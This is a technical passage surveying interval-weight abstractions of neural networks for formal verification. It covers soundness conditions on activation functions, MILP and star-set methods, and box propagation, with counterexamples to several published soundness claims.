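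No other choice of weights would avoid this. The merged neuron is never negative and the output has no bias, so with a fixed outgoing weight the output could not be positive for one input and negative for another. But the original network outputs 2/3 at x = 1/3 and −2 at x = 1.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, with incoming weights of 1 and −1, has the same property. Its first output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. The merged neuron needs an incoming weight of 0.5 for positive x and −0.5 for negative x. No fixed weights, even outside the intervals, would work for both. An ordinary network with one hidden ReLU neuron has a constant output on at least one side of some point, because the neuron is inactive there or its incoming weight is zero, but the absolute value of x is not constant over any range of x.

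A sound analysis therefore has to cover every instantiation, not just one, such as the network that uses the midpoint of every interval. In the original four-neuron example, the midpoints of [1, 3] and [−4, 4] are 2 and 0, so the midpoint network always outputs 0. Checking only that network would suggest that the output never falls below −1, although the original network's output reaches −4.

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* sets much stricter conditions under which one ordinary network is enough. All neurons in a group must have the same bias, the same activation function and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. In the paper's example, two source neurons with equal values have weights of 1 and 3 to one target and 2 and 2 to another. Both totals are 4, so the smaller network has a single edge with weight 4. The interval rule would give this edge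 the interval 2·[1, 3] = [2, 6]. Sotoudeh and Thakur's construction would give a weight of 4 for every input that activates the sources, because neurons with equal values always have equal shares.

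## Which activation functions keep the guarantee

The soundness proof for ReLU networks relies on ReLU being continuous and never having negative outputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur use these two properties as conditions under which merging is safe in any network. The sigmoid function, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, satisfies both. Leaky ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) can have negative outputs, so applying the unchanged merging rule to them can give a false proof of safety.

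### The two conditions

The merging rule is sound for every network and every partition of its hidden layers if the activation function σ has

- non-negative outputs: σ(z) ≥ 0 for every number z;
- the weakened intermediate value property: for any numbers a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, there is a number b between a₁ and aₙ (or equal to one of them) for which σ(b) = (σ(a₁) + … + σ(aₙ)) / n.

In the proof, a₁ to aₙ are the pre-activation sums of the neurons in a group, and b is the pre-activation sum at which the merged neuron's value equals the mean of the group's values. If the neurons' outputs are non-negative, the merged neuron's outgoing weights stay inside their intervals.

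Every continuous function has the weakened property, because the mean lies between the smallest and largest values and a continuous function takes every value in between. The function doesn't have to be increasing. For example, e^(−z²) rises and then falls but satisfies both conditions.

Continuity is not strictly necessary. Sotoudeh and Thakur construct a function that takes every rational value on every interval and never takes an irrational value. The function has the weakened property because the mean of rational numbers is rational, but it is not continuous, since it takes the values 1 and 2 and never √2. Nobody would train a network with this function, so in practice the condition amounts to continuity.

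As printed, the theorem requires both conditions for every activation function in the network, but the proof needs them only in layers with merged neurons. As in the ReLU case, the output layer can have any activation function. The framework assumes that each neuron's activation depends only on its own sum, so it doesn't cover max pooling, which takes the largest of several neurons' values.

### When a group has values of both signs

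Leaky ReLU returns z when z is positive and a fraction of z when z is negative. Sotoudeh and Thakur test it with that fraction set to 0.5, on the same small network they use for ReLU. The network has hidden neurons h₁ and h₂, with incoming weights 1 and −1, and outputs y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁ and y₃ = h₂.

For x = 1, the hidden values are 1 and −0.5, so the outputs are (0.5, 1, −0.5). As before, the merged neuron has an incoming weight of [−1, 1] and outgoing weights of 2, [0, 2] and [0, 2]. None of the outgoing weights can be negative, so every output either has the same sign as the merged neuron or is 0. The abstract network therefore can't produce y₂ = 1 together with y₃ = −0.5. If the merged neuron took the mean of the hidden values, 0.25, it would need outgoing weights of 2, 4 and −2 to produce the original outputs.

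Suppose a property forbids outputs where y₂ is at least 0.5 and y₃ is at most −0.25. The abstract network can't produce any such output, so a verifier would declare the original network safe for all inputs, even though the original violates the property at x = 1.

A smaller slope doesn't solve the problem. With a slope of 0.01, the outputs at x = 1 are (0.99, 1, −0.01), so y₂ and y₃ still have opposite signs. To match them, the merged neuron would need outgoing weights of about 2.02 and −0.02, which are just outside their intervals. Widening these two intervals slightly would include those weights, but no amount of widening them works if the second hidden neuron's incoming weight is −100 instead of −1. The hidden values at x = 1 are then 1 and −1, so y₁ = 0. Since the weight to y₁ is exactly 2, the merged neuron must be 0. Then y₂ is also 0, whatever its weight, while the original network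 gives 1.

### When the activation function jumps

Sotoudeh and Thakur's other counterexample uses a threshold function that returns z if z is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. This function is never negative, but it jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 1.

In the same network, the hidden values for x = 1 are now 1 and 0, and the outputs are (1, 1, 0). The merged neuron receives a sum between −1 and 1, so its value is either 0 or 1. This makes y₁ either 0 or 2, so it cannot match the original output of 1. The same happens for every x from 1 up to, but not including, 2, because the mean of the hidden values is x/2, and the merged neuron cannot output a value strictly between 0 and 1. For x ≥ 2, the merged neuron can take the mean value again.

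The consequences depend on the property being checked. At x = 1, the abstract network's lowest and highest values for y₁ are 0 and 2, and this range contains the original network's output of 1. But if outputs with y₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 are forbidden, the abstract network produces no forbidden output at x = 1, even though the original network does.

Sotoudeh and Thakur fill the gap by replacing the threshold function in the abstract network with a set-valued one. The new function can return any number from 0 to 1 when the sum is exactly 1, and returns the same single value as before everywhere else. For x = 1, the merged neuron can then receive the sum 1 and take the value 0.5, and outgoing weights of 2, 2 and 0 give the correct outputs. The original network keeps its ordinary threshold function, whose value at 1 is one of those the set-valued version allows.

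### In what sense the conditions are necessary

Sotoudeh and Thakur describe their conditions as both necessary and sufficient. The conditions are necessary in the sense that if an activation function has both positive and negative outputs, or lacks the weakened intermediate value property, merging is unsound for at least one network and partition.

For an activation function σ with outputs of both signs, the proof uses a network with two hidden neurons. One neuron's incoming weight is a number where σ is negative, and the other's is a number where σ is positive. Each neuron feeds its own output with weight 1, so the two outputs have opposite signs for the input 1. After merging, both outgoing weights are in [0, 2], so the abstract outputs can't have opposite signs. For a function without the weakened property, the proof uses a network whose incoming weights are the numbers a₁ to aₙ that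 violate the property, with a single output that adds up all the hidden values.

Many abstractions of tanh or Leaky ReLU networks are still sound. The averaging argument works for a given input as long as no group contains both positive and negative values. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* merges only neurons with equal values, which can't have mixed signs, so its method applies directly to tanh and Leaky ReLU. In general, though, a program can't tell from the weights alone whether a group will mix signs, and would need bounds on the neurons' values.

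The sufficient condition requires σ to have non-negative outputs, but the necessity theorem does not rule out functions whose outputs are never positive. These functions also keep the guarantee, because if all values in a group are negative or zero, the minus signs cancel and their shares of the total are still non-negative. The first condition can therefore be relaxed to require only that σ not have outputs of both signs.

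### The claim that continuity is enough

Lal and Prabhakar state that their annotated version of the abstraction is sound for any continuous activation function, such as tanh. This claim extends an earlier remark by Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, who expected the abstraction to carry over to more complex activation functions "in a straightforward manner". Lal and Prabhakar's 2023 paper gives its soundness theorems without proofs and doesn't cite Sotoudeh and Thakur, who had published the Leaky ReLU counterexample three years earlier.

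The counterexample also applies to annotated networks. It meets all of Lal and Prabhakar's requirements, because leaky ReLU is continuous, both hidden neurons use it, and the partition leaves the inputs and outputs unmerged. The merged neuron has the annotation L = 2, and its outgoing weights are the plain hulls, which are exactly 1 for y₁ and [0, 1] for y₂ and y₃. Each output is the weight times 2 times the merged neuron's value. If this value is the mean, 0.25, as their theorem requires, then y₂ = 1 needs a weight of 2 and y₃ = −0.5 needs a weight of −1, both outside [0, 1]. No other value works either, because neither weight can be negative, so y₂ and y₃ can't have opposite signs.

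Tanh fails as well, and with a second hidden layer the error can affect the range of a single output. Consider a network without biases where

- the first hidden layer computes h₁ = tanh(3x) and h₂ = tanh(−3x);
- the second hidden layer computes t₁ = tanh(3h₁) and t₂ = tanh(−3h₂);
- the output is y = t₁ + t₂.

For x = 1, h₁ is about 0.995 and h₂ about −0.995, so t₁ and t₂ are both about 0.995 and y is about 1.99. Merging h₁ and h₂ into one neuron m gives a weight in [0, 3] from m to t₁ and a weight in [−3, 0] from m to t₂, each multiplied by the annotation of 2. Because these weights never have the same sign, t₁ and t₂ can't both be positive. Tanh is always below 1, so y stays below 1 for every input. An exact analysis of the abstract network would therefore give an upper bound of 1 on y, although the original network reaches about 1.99. Box propagation avoids this error because it bounds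 t₁ and t₂ separately.

Lal and Prabhakar do account for signs when they compute the outputs of an interval network, by splitting the input set so that no input neuron changes sign within a part. Their theorem needs a similar restriction, to continuous activation functions that don't output both positive and negative values. The restricted theorem still covers ReLU and sigmoid, so the error doesn't affect their results for the ACAS Xu networks, which use ReLU.

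### Shifting negative activations

Sotoudeh and Thakur repair networks with negative activations by adding a constant to every hidden value and subtracting its effect in the next layer. Suppose that no hidden value falls below C, a negative number, for any input in some region. The new activation function is

σ′(z) = max(σ(z) + |C|, 0).

Within the region, σ(z) + |C| is never negative, so the maximum changes nothing there. It only ensures that σ′ is non-negative for all other inputs too. To cancel the shift, each target neuron t gets the new bias

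b(t) − |C| · Σₛ w(s,t),

where the sum runs over the neurons of the previous layer. The shifted network gives the same outputs as the original for every input in the region, and the ordinary merging rule is sound for it. Sotoudeh and Thakur write biases as weights from a constant neuron, so their construction adds at most one neuron per layer. A network that already has biases doesn't need the extra neuron.

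In the Leaky ReLU example, the hidden values are at least −0.5 for x between −1 and 1, so C = −0.5 is enough. For x = 1, subtracting C changes the hidden values from 1 and −0.5 to 1.5 and 0. Output biases of −1, −0.5 and −0.5 offset this shift, so the outputs are still (0.5, 1, −0.5).

If we now merge the hidden neurons, their mean is 0.75. The merged neuron takes this value when its sum is 0.25, which the incoming weight of [−1, 1] allows. Outgoing weights of 2, 2 and 0 then give

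2·0.75 − 1 = 0.5, 2·0.75 − 0.5 = 1, and 0·0.75 − 0.5 = −0.5.

All three weights are inside their original intervals.

Tanh never falls below −1, so C = −1 works for every input. Leaky ReLU has no lower limit, so its shift is valid only for a bounded set of inputs. A query outside that set needs a new shift and a new abstract network, which loses one of the advantages of interval-weight abstraction.

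Sotoudeh and Thakur note that C doesn't have to be a tight bound. A loose bound keeps the abstraction sound but makes it less precise, because the interval weights then multiply larger values. For x = 1, the abstract network with C = −0.5 allows y₂ to be anything from −0.5 to 2.5, while the true value is 1. With C = −10, the range is −10 to 12. For a quick bound, they suggest Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's method for upper limits, which combines the norms of the weight matrices with a box around the inputs. Such estimates can grow with every layer, so a deep Leaky ReLU network may need much tighter bounds before the abstraction is useful. The construction works just as well with a separate C for each layer, which would also help.

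Leaky ReLU also has an exact alternative that doesn't depend on the inputs. Leaky ReLU with slope c for negative z equals ReLU(z) − c·ReLU(−z), so two ReLU neurons can replace each Leaky ReLU neuron, but this doubles the size of the hidden layers before any merging.

| Activation function | Lowest output | Continuous? | Is merging always sound? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | yes | yes | none needed |
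| Sigmoid | above 0 | yes | yes | none needed |
| Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ) | above 0 | yes | yes | none needed |
| Tanh | above −1 | yes | no | shift by 1, valid for all inputs |
| GELU, common in language models | about −0.17 | yes | no | shift by 0.17, valid for all inputs |
| Leaky ReLU | no limit | yes | no | shift for a bounded input set, or two ReLUs per neuron |
| Threshold at 1 | 0 | no | no | set-valued version that fills the jump |

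### From intervals to octagons and polyhedra

In an INN, each weight varies independently of the others. Sotoudeh and Thakur generalize this to abstract neural networks, where each layer has a set of possible weight matrices. The abstract domain determines the form of these sets. Intervals limit each weight separately, octagons also limit the sum and difference of any two weights, and polyhedra allow any linear inequalities between the weights. The conditions on the activation function stay the same.

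The additional constraints can preserve relationships that intervals lose. In the example network with ordinary ReLU, y₁ always equals y₂ + y₃. The interval version can violate this at x = 1. If the merged neuron has the value 1 and the outgoing weights are 2, 0 and 0, the outputs are (2, 0, 0). An octagon can require the weights to y₂ and y₃ to add up to 2, the same as the weight to y₁. Every output of the octagon version then satisfies y₁ = y₂ + y₃.

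Such a set must include every weight matrix that the soundness proof might need. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these matrices mergings. A merging gives every neuron a share within its group, averages the original weights using these shares, and multiplies the result by the size of the source group. In the example, if the hidden neurons have shares p and 1 − p, the outgoing weights are 2, 2p and 2 − 2p. There are infinitely many mergings because p can be any number from 0 to 1.

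Convex domains avoid this problem. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, which is true of intervals, octagons and polyhedra. Every merging is a weighted average of binary mergings, in which one neuron in each group has the whole share. In the example, the binary mergings are (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2), so any convex set that contains these two contains all the other mergings. When the targets are merged as well, the coefficient of each binary merging is the product of the shares of the neurons it selects, and these products add up to 1.

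For instance, suppose two sources are merged, and their two targets are also merged. The sources have weights 1 and −2 to the first target and 7 and −8 to the second. The four binary mergings give the weights 2, −4, 14 and −16. With source shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and equal target shares, the coefficients are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125, and the merged weight is the weighted sum, 3.5.

The number of binary mergings is finite but can be huge because it is the product of all the group sizes in both layers. For two ACAS Xu layers, each divided into six groups of six neurons and two groups of seven, it is about 5.2 × 10¹². Intervals and octagons don't require enumerating these mergings, but polyhedra have no equally simple shortcut. Intervals need only the smallest and largest weight between each pair of groups. Each octagon constraint involves only two weights and therefore at most four groups,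 but an octagon over the 64 abstract weights between these layers can have 8,064 constraints on pairs of weights, in addition to the 128 interval endpoints.

The resulting network may also be harder to analyze. In an INN, two linear bounds replace each product of weight and value. These bounds still work if the linked weights are on edges from the same source neuron, as in the example. If the edges come from different source neurons, the products involve different unknown values, and the link between the weights generally can't be written as a linear constraint.

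Sotoudeh and Thakur published code for their framework but no experiments, and left the effect on verification times to future work. They expect a speed-up similar to the one Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal measured, but those measurements covered only intervals. Their work therefore does not test whether octagons or polyhedra add enough precision to justify the computation they require on a network the size of ACAS Xu.

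## Computing the output range of the abstract network

Most verification tools can't compute the output range of an abstract network because they require every weight to be a single number. Researchers have used four methods instead. Mixed-integer programming finds the exact range, but the published constraints fail for negative inputs. Interval star sets and box propagation may overestimate the range but never miss a possible output. The fourth method replaces the abstract network with two ordinary networks. It can miss outputs that the original network produces, so its results are not proofs.

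### Why ordinary verifiers need fixed weights

An ordinary verifier treats the weights as constants, so each neuron's sum is a linear expression in its inputs, such as 2v₁ − 3v₂ + 1. With interval weights, the sum contains products of unknown weights and unknown inputs, which linear programming can't express directly.

Bondalakunta and Prabhakar therefore state that existing verification engines cannot be applied to INNs. Meyer (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, similarly observes that the tools in a large survey and in the 2021 verification competition all assume fixed weights and biases.

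There is at least one exception. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents auto_LiRPA, a software library that computes linear lower and upper bounds on a network's outputs. The library handles weights in the same way as inputs, so the weights can vary too, but it has to replace each product of unknowns with linear bounds, which makes the output bounds less precise. Xu and colleagues used this feature to limit how much a network's training loss can change when its weights move slightly. Merging can produce much wider intervals, such as the [−4, 4] in the four-neuron example.

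Interval weights also make the output hard to analyze even for a single input. In an ordinary network, running the network once gives that output. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* that with interval weights, it is NP-complete to decide whether a single input can lead to outputs on both sides of a threshold. This is because an interval weight can act as an unknown input. If the input is 1 and the weight interval is [0, 1], the next neuron can take any value from 0 to 1, and the analysis of later layers must account for all of these values.

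### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal encode the abstract network as a MILP. Giving each weight its own variable would reintroduce the products of unknowns, so they use only the two endpoints of each interval.

This works because the values of the previous layer are not negative, so each product is smallest at the lower end of the weight interval and largest at the upper end. The sum that neuron t receives can then be any number from L(t) to U(t), where

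L(t) = Σₛ Wˡ(s,t)·v(s) + bˡ(t) and U(t) = Σₛ Wᵘ(s,t)·v(s) + bᵘ(t).

Both expressions are linear in the values v(s). For each neuron t, the program has a variable v(t) for its value, a variable q(t) that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- v(t) ≥ L(t)
- v(t) ≥ 0
- v(t) ≤ U(t) + M·q(t)
- v(t) ≤ M·(1 − q(t))

M is a constant at least as large as the absolute value of any sum in the network. If q(t) = 0, the last constraint has no effect, and v(t) can be any non-negative number from L(t) to U(t). If q(t) = 1, the third constraint has no effect, and v(t) must be 0, which the first constraint allows only if L(t) ≤ 0.

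Together, these cases give exactly the values that ReLU can return:

| Range of sums | With q(t) = 0 | With q(t) = 1 | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | impossible | 1 to 3 |
| −2 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 to 3 |
| −3 to −1 | impossible | 0 | 0 |

The solver then minimizes and maximizes each output, subject to the constraints of all layers and the limits on the inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five outputs, so there are ten optimization problems. The published constraints apply ReLU to the output neurons too, so the computed range never goes below 0. An output y without ReLU needs only the constraints L(y) ≤ y ≤ U(y) and no q.

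In the four-neuron example, merging all hidden neurons gives one hidden neuron with value h, an incoming weight of [1, 3] and an outgoing weight of [−4, 4]. The input x is between 0 and 1. When the hidden neuron is active, h is between x and 3x, and the output y is between −4h and 4h. The largest possible h is 3, at x = 1, so the exact output range of the abstract network is [−12, 12], while that of the original network is only [−4, 0].

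If M is too small, the constraints exclude values the network can produce. With M = 0.5 in the example, h cannot exceed 0.5, and the computed range of −2 to 2 misses the original network's output of −4. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal estimate M from the norms of the weights and biases and a box around the inputs.

A very large M causes numerical problems instead. By default, the commercial solver Gurobi accepts 0.00001 as a whole number. With M = 10¹⁰, that tolerance lets a neuron's value exceed U(t) by 100,000. Box propagation, described below, can give each neuron its own M, which is usually much smaller.

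In Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's experiments on ACAS Xu networks, the time to build and encode the abstraction rose gradually with the number of abstract neurons. Gurobi's solving time made up most of the total and rose steeply beyond a certain size. On the unmerged network, Gurobi did not return a result. Merging neurons helps because each hidden ReLU needs its own binary variable q, so a smaller network has fewer of them.

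The method is also useful without merging. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, apply it to explanations of how an input would have to change for a classifier to decide differently. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant which credit rating would get the loan approved. If the bank retrains its model before the applicant returns, the advice may no longer hold. Jiang and colleagues put an interval around every trained weight and use a MILP to check whether the advice holds for all networks within these intervals. Because this problem is computationally hard, Marzari and colleagues sample networks from the intervals instead, which scales better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

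### Why the constraints fail for negative inputs

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state that their constraints describe each layer exactly, whatever the values of its source neurons. Their proof assumes that a larger weight gives a larger product with the source neuron's value, which is false when that value is negative.

Suppose the input is −1, the weight interval is [−1, 1], and there is no bias. The weighted input can be anything from −1 to 1, so the neuron's value after ReLU can be anything from 0 to 1. But the formulas give L = (−1)·(−1) = 1 and U = 1·(−1) = −1. The constraints then have no solution, because they require the value to be at least 1 and also at most −1 (if q = 0) or at most 0 (if q = 1).

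The user notices that something is wrong if the solver reports that the problem has no solution, but the error is harder to spot when the input set contains both negative and non-negative numbers. For inputs from −1 to 0.5, the constraints exclude every negative input, so the solver returns a maximum of 0.5, while the true maximum is 1.

A wide bias interval can hide the error even for a single input. With a bias of [−3, 3] and the input −1, the formulas give sums from −2 to 2, but the true range is −4 to 4. The solver would return a maximum of 2 instead of 4.

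Hidden values in a ReLU network are never negative, so only the first layer, where inputs can be negative, needs a correction. Lal and Prabhakar describe a suitable one for their own method. They divide the input set into parts in which no input changes sign, then swap the ends of the weight interval for every negative input. For the input −1 and the weight interval [−1, 1], this gives the correct bounds L = 1·(−1) = −1 and U = (−1)·(−1) = 1. The overall output range runs from the smallest minimum to the largest maximum across all parts.

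If all k inputs can take either sign, splitting the input region by sign gives 2ᵏ parts, or 32 for ACAS Xu. A single MILP can cover all of these parts with one additional binary variable per input. It represents each input as x = p − n, where p and n are non-negative and the binary variable forces at least one of them to be 0. The product of weight and input then lies between Wˡp − Wᵘn and Wᵘp − Wˡn, which are both linear.

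### Interval star sets

Bondalakunta and Prabhakar developed a method that carries whole sets of values through the network, layer by layer. It extends star sets, a common representation in ordinary neural network verification. A star set consists of a center c, some vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. It contains every point

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. In an interval star set, the entries of the center and the vectors are intervals, and the coefficients must be non-negative.

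The method represents a set of inputs by a center, which is the lowest corner of a box surrounding the set, and one unit vector per input dimension. Each coefficient is the distance from that corner along one axis, so it is never negative, even when the input is. For example, a single input ranging from −1 to 1 has the center −1, the vector 1, and a coefficient α between 0 and 2.

To apply a layer's weights and biases, the method multiplies the center and the vectors by the interval weight matrix and adds the interval biases to the center. The constraints on the coefficients stay the same. This step is fast because it needs only interval arithmetic, but it can add points that the network cannot reach. In the example, a weight interval of [−1, 1] turns both the center and the vector into [−1, 1]. The resulting set is [−1, 1] + α·[−1, 1], which ranges from −3 to 3 when α = 2, while the true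 sums range only from −1 to 1.

The excess arises because the weight appears in both the center and the vector, and the interval star lets it take a different value in each. Splitting the inputs at 0 avoids this here because both halves can then use 0 as their center, with x = α on one side and x = −α on the other.

The method handles the ReLUs one neuron at a time:

1. Divide the set into a part where the neuron's sum is at least 0 and a part where it is at most 0.
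2. Use linear programming to check whether each part is empty, and discard it if so.
3. Leave the non-negative part as it is, and set the neuron's value to 0 in the other part.

Every neuron can double the number of sets, so a network with N neurons can require up to 2ᴺ linear programs, each with N constraints in addition to those that describe the inputs and the property. If every weight and bias is a single number, the method reduces to ordinary star-set verification, which is exact for ReLU networks.

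### The intersection is not exact

Step 1, which intersects the set with a half-space, is not exact for interval stars, although Bondalakunta and Prabhakar state that it is exact for them as well. A counterexample is the interval star with the center [−1, 1] and no vectors, which represents all numbers from −1 to 1. Its intersection with x ≥ 0 should be [0, 1].

The published rule keeps all coefficients for which at least one choice of center and vectors satisfies the new constraint. The center 1 satisfies x ≥ 0, so the rule excludes no coefficients here. The rule restricts only the coefficients, not the choices within the intervals. Since all the variation here comes from the center interval, the result is still [−1, 1].

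The method remains sound because the computed intersection contains the true one, but it can be less precise than box propagation. Consider a network with the input 1, one hidden ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of [−1, 1], and an output without ReLU that multiplies the hidden value by −1. The hidden value lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −1 and 0, which is the range box propagation finds. The interval star keeps negative numbers in the part that should be non-negative, so its output range is −1 to 1. Running both methods and keeping the tighter bound at each end fixes this, and the result is sound because both ranges contain the true one.

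### What the timings cover

Bondalakunta and Prabhakar compared interval stars with the MILP method on random networks with two inputs and on three ACAS Xu networks. For ACAS Xu, they turned the weights and biases into intervals with a perturbation of 0.00001.

| Network | Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Interval stars | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 × 15 | 1.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Random | 20 × 20 | 2.3 s | "model unbounded" |
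| Random | 20 × 50 | 10.0 s | "model unbounded" |
| ACAS Xu 2_9 | 6 × 50 | 36 s | 321 s |
| ACAS Xu 3_7 | 6 × 50 | 114 s | 584 s |
| ACAS Xu 5_7 | 6 × 50 | 92 s | 595 s |

Interval stars were five to nine times as fast as the MILP on the ACAS Xu networks, but the MILP was more than four times as fast on the only random network that both methods could solve. The paper attributes the two MILP failures to large constants (M) in the encoding, so a smaller M for each neuron might have helped.

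None of these networks was a merged abstraction. The ACAS Xu networks kept all 300 hidden neurons, and their intervals were tiny, so they behaved almost like ordinary networks. Merging produces fewer neurons but much wider intervals. In the example with the center [−1, 1], neither part of the split is empty, and wide intervals probably make such splits more common. The timings therefore don't show which method is faster on merged networks. The comparison also leaves out the computed ranges, so it can't show how much precision the faster method gives up.

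Whether the MILP solver finishes depends on the input set as well as the number of neurons. Despite the earlier failure on an unmerged network, Gurobi solved all three perturbed ACAS Xu networks within ten minutes. The input set was small, with the first input fixed and the second varying by less than 0.01.

### A lower and an upper network

Lal and Prabhakar proposed a method that works with ordinary verifiers. They build a lower network from the lower ends of all weight and bias intervals, and an upper network from the upper ends. Both networks multiply the weights by the group sizes, which the annotated abstraction stores separately. An existing tool analyses each network, and the method takes the convex hull of the two results, the smallest convex set that contains both, as the output set of the abstract network. For negative inputs, the method uses the sign splitting described above.

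According to their theorem, an output is possible for a non-negative input exactly when it lies between the outputs of the lower and upper networks. This is true for a single neuron with known non-negative source values, but not for a network with several layers.

Evaluating only the lower and upper networks can miss possible outputs. Suppose the input is 1 and there are two hidden neurons, each with an incoming weight of [0, 1], whose outgoing weights are exactly 1 and −1. The hidden values are both 0 in the lower network and both 1 in the upper network, so both networks output 0 and the method gives the range [0, 0]. But the incoming weights are independent, so the hidden values can also be 1 and 0, which gives an output of 1. If the output has no ReLU, −1 is possible too.

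When the outgoing weight is negative, the output is smallest for the highest hidden value, which occurs only in the upper network, so lower hidden values do not always lead to a lower output.

This can lead to a false proof about an original network. Suppose the original has one input x between 0 and 1 and two groups of three hidden neurons, without biases:

- The first group has incoming weights 0, 1 and 1, and every outgoing weight is 1.
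- The second group has incoming weights 0, 0 and 1, and every outgoing weight is −1.

The original output is 2x − x = x. Merging each group gives two hidden neurons with incoming weights of [0, 1] and outgoing weights of 3 and −3. The lower network outputs 0 − 0 = 0, and the upper network outputs 3x − 3x = 0. The method would therefore wrongly conclude that the output stays below 0.5, although the original network outputs 1 at x = 1.

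Lal and Prabhakar's results show a sign of this error. They tested the method on TORA, a standard control problem with a cart and a rotor. The controller is a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, and its output becomes the new value of the fourth state variable at every step. After two steps, their analysis of the original network puts this variable between 2.64 and 2.84. The abstract network gives a range of 6.0 to 3.11 × 10⁷ with seven neurons per hidden layer, and 5.0 to 6.8 × 10⁶ with 13. A sound range would have to contain the original network's values, but neither range contains any of them.

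The two abstract ranges also conflict. Splitting groups can only remove behavior from an abstract network, so the range for 13 neurons should lie inside the range for seven. But the range for 13 starts at 5.0, and the range for seven starts at 6.0. For four and six steps, the abstract ranges start at 0 and do contain the original ranges, but that doesn't make the method sound.

At two steps, the method took an average of 0.11 seconds with seven neurons per layer, compared with 13.73 seconds for the original controller. On four ACAS Xu networks, it took between 3.7 and 5.6 seconds to return "safe" with 25 neurons per layer. These verdicts may be correct, but they need confirmation from a sound method.

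The lower and upper networks give valid bounds if the inputs and all weights after the first layer are non-negative. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* uses this fact for ordinary networks.

That 2026 paper builds networks with non-negative weights, so box propagation only requires evaluating each layer at the lower and upper ends of its input interval. But trained networks usually have both positive and negative weights.

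If there are several outputs, the convex hull of the lower and upper networks' outputs can miss possible outputs, even with non-negative weights. Suppose the input 1 feeds two outputs through independent weights of [0, 1]. The lower network gives (0, 0) and the upper network gives (1, 1), so the hull is the line segment between them, which excludes the possible output (1, 0). This doesn't affect the TORA controller, which has a single output.

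A sound version of the idea needs one ordinary network with twice as many hidden neurons, because each abstract neuron is split into a lower and an upper copy. The lower copy uses the lower end of each weight interval, and takes its input from the lower copy of the preceding neuron if that end is non-negative and from the upper copy if it is negative. The upper copy uses the upper end, and takes its input from the upper copy if that end is non-negative and from the lower copy if it is negative. In the example with outgoing weights 1 and −1, this gives the correct range of −1 to 1. An ordinary verifier can analyse the combined network, but the doubling cancels part of the reduction in size.

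### Box propagation

Box propagation needs no solver and also works with interval weights. To multiply a weight interval by a value interval, the program computes all four products of their endpoints and keeps the smallest and the largest. It then adds up the resulting intervals and the bias interval, and applies the activation function to both endpoints of the sum.

Each step covers every possible choice of weights, biases and source values, so the method is sound for an INN with any monotone activation function. It handles negative inputs because the four products account for all combinations of signs. For a function that both rises and falls, such as GELU, the program has to find the lowest and highest values over the whole interval instead of evaluating the function only at the endpoints.

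Merging neurons never makes box propagation more precise, because the interval computed for each output of the abstract network contains the one computed for the same output of the original network. The proof shows, layer by layer, that the interval of each abstract neuron contains the intervals of all the neurons merged into it.

This is true in the input layer, where nothing is merged. Now assume that it is true for a group A of source neurons. Let [a, b] be the interval of the abstract neuron, [aₛ, bₛ] the interval of an original neuron s in A, and H the hull of the weights between A and the target group. For every target neuron t in that group,

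w(s,t)·[aₛ, bₛ] ⊆ H·[a, b],

because w(s,t) lies in H and [aₛ, bₛ] lies in [a, b]. The group A contributes |A| such terms to the sum of t. Together they lie in |A|·H·[a, b], which is exactly what the abstract edge contributes. The bias of t lies in the merged bias interval, and a monotone activation function preserves the inclusion. The claim is therefore also true for the next layer, and by induction for the unmerged outputs.

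The proof makes no assumption about the signs of the values. Box propagation on the abstract network therefore gives valid bounds for the original network even with Leaky ReLU or tanh, where the abstract network may be unable to produce some of the original's outputs. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's Leaky ReLU example, the original network outputs (0.5, 1, −0.5) at x = 1, which the abstract network can't produce. Box propagation on the abstract network gives the merged neuron the interval [−0.5, 1] and each of the three outputs the interval [−1, 2], which contains all three original values. On the original network, box propagation gives exactly (0.5, 1, −0.5), because each weight and hidden value is a single number.

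There is little reason to merge neurons just to run box propagation. On an unmerged ACAS Xu network, box propagation needs about 26,000 multiplications, which take a tiny fraction of a second, and its bounds are at least as good as those from the merged network. An abstraction can be useful only with a more precise analysis that is too slow for the original network.

### Tighter bounds for interval weights

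Meyer developed two methods that lie between box propagation and an exact solver. Both apply to networks with interval inputs, weights and biases, whether or not the intervals come from merging. Meyer knew of no earlier method for the same problem, although Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal had already published one.

Mixed monotonicity relies on the fact that an output that can only rise with some unknown is highest at that unknown's upper end. The method bounds the derivative of each output with respect to every unknown, meaning every input, weight and bias. It uses these bounds to choose two opposite corners of the box of unknowns, evaluates the network there, and adds a correction for every unknown whose derivative could have either sign. It repeats this for every sequence of consecutive layers that ends at the current one, and intersects the resulting ranges.

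The other method, error-based symbolic interval propagation, carries a formula and an error term for each neuron through the network. The formula is linear in the inputs when the weights are fixed, but with interval weights it contains products of weights from different layers, and the number of terms grows very quickly. For three layers of 20 neurons, Meyer calculates that the formulas would need up to 215 gigabytes.

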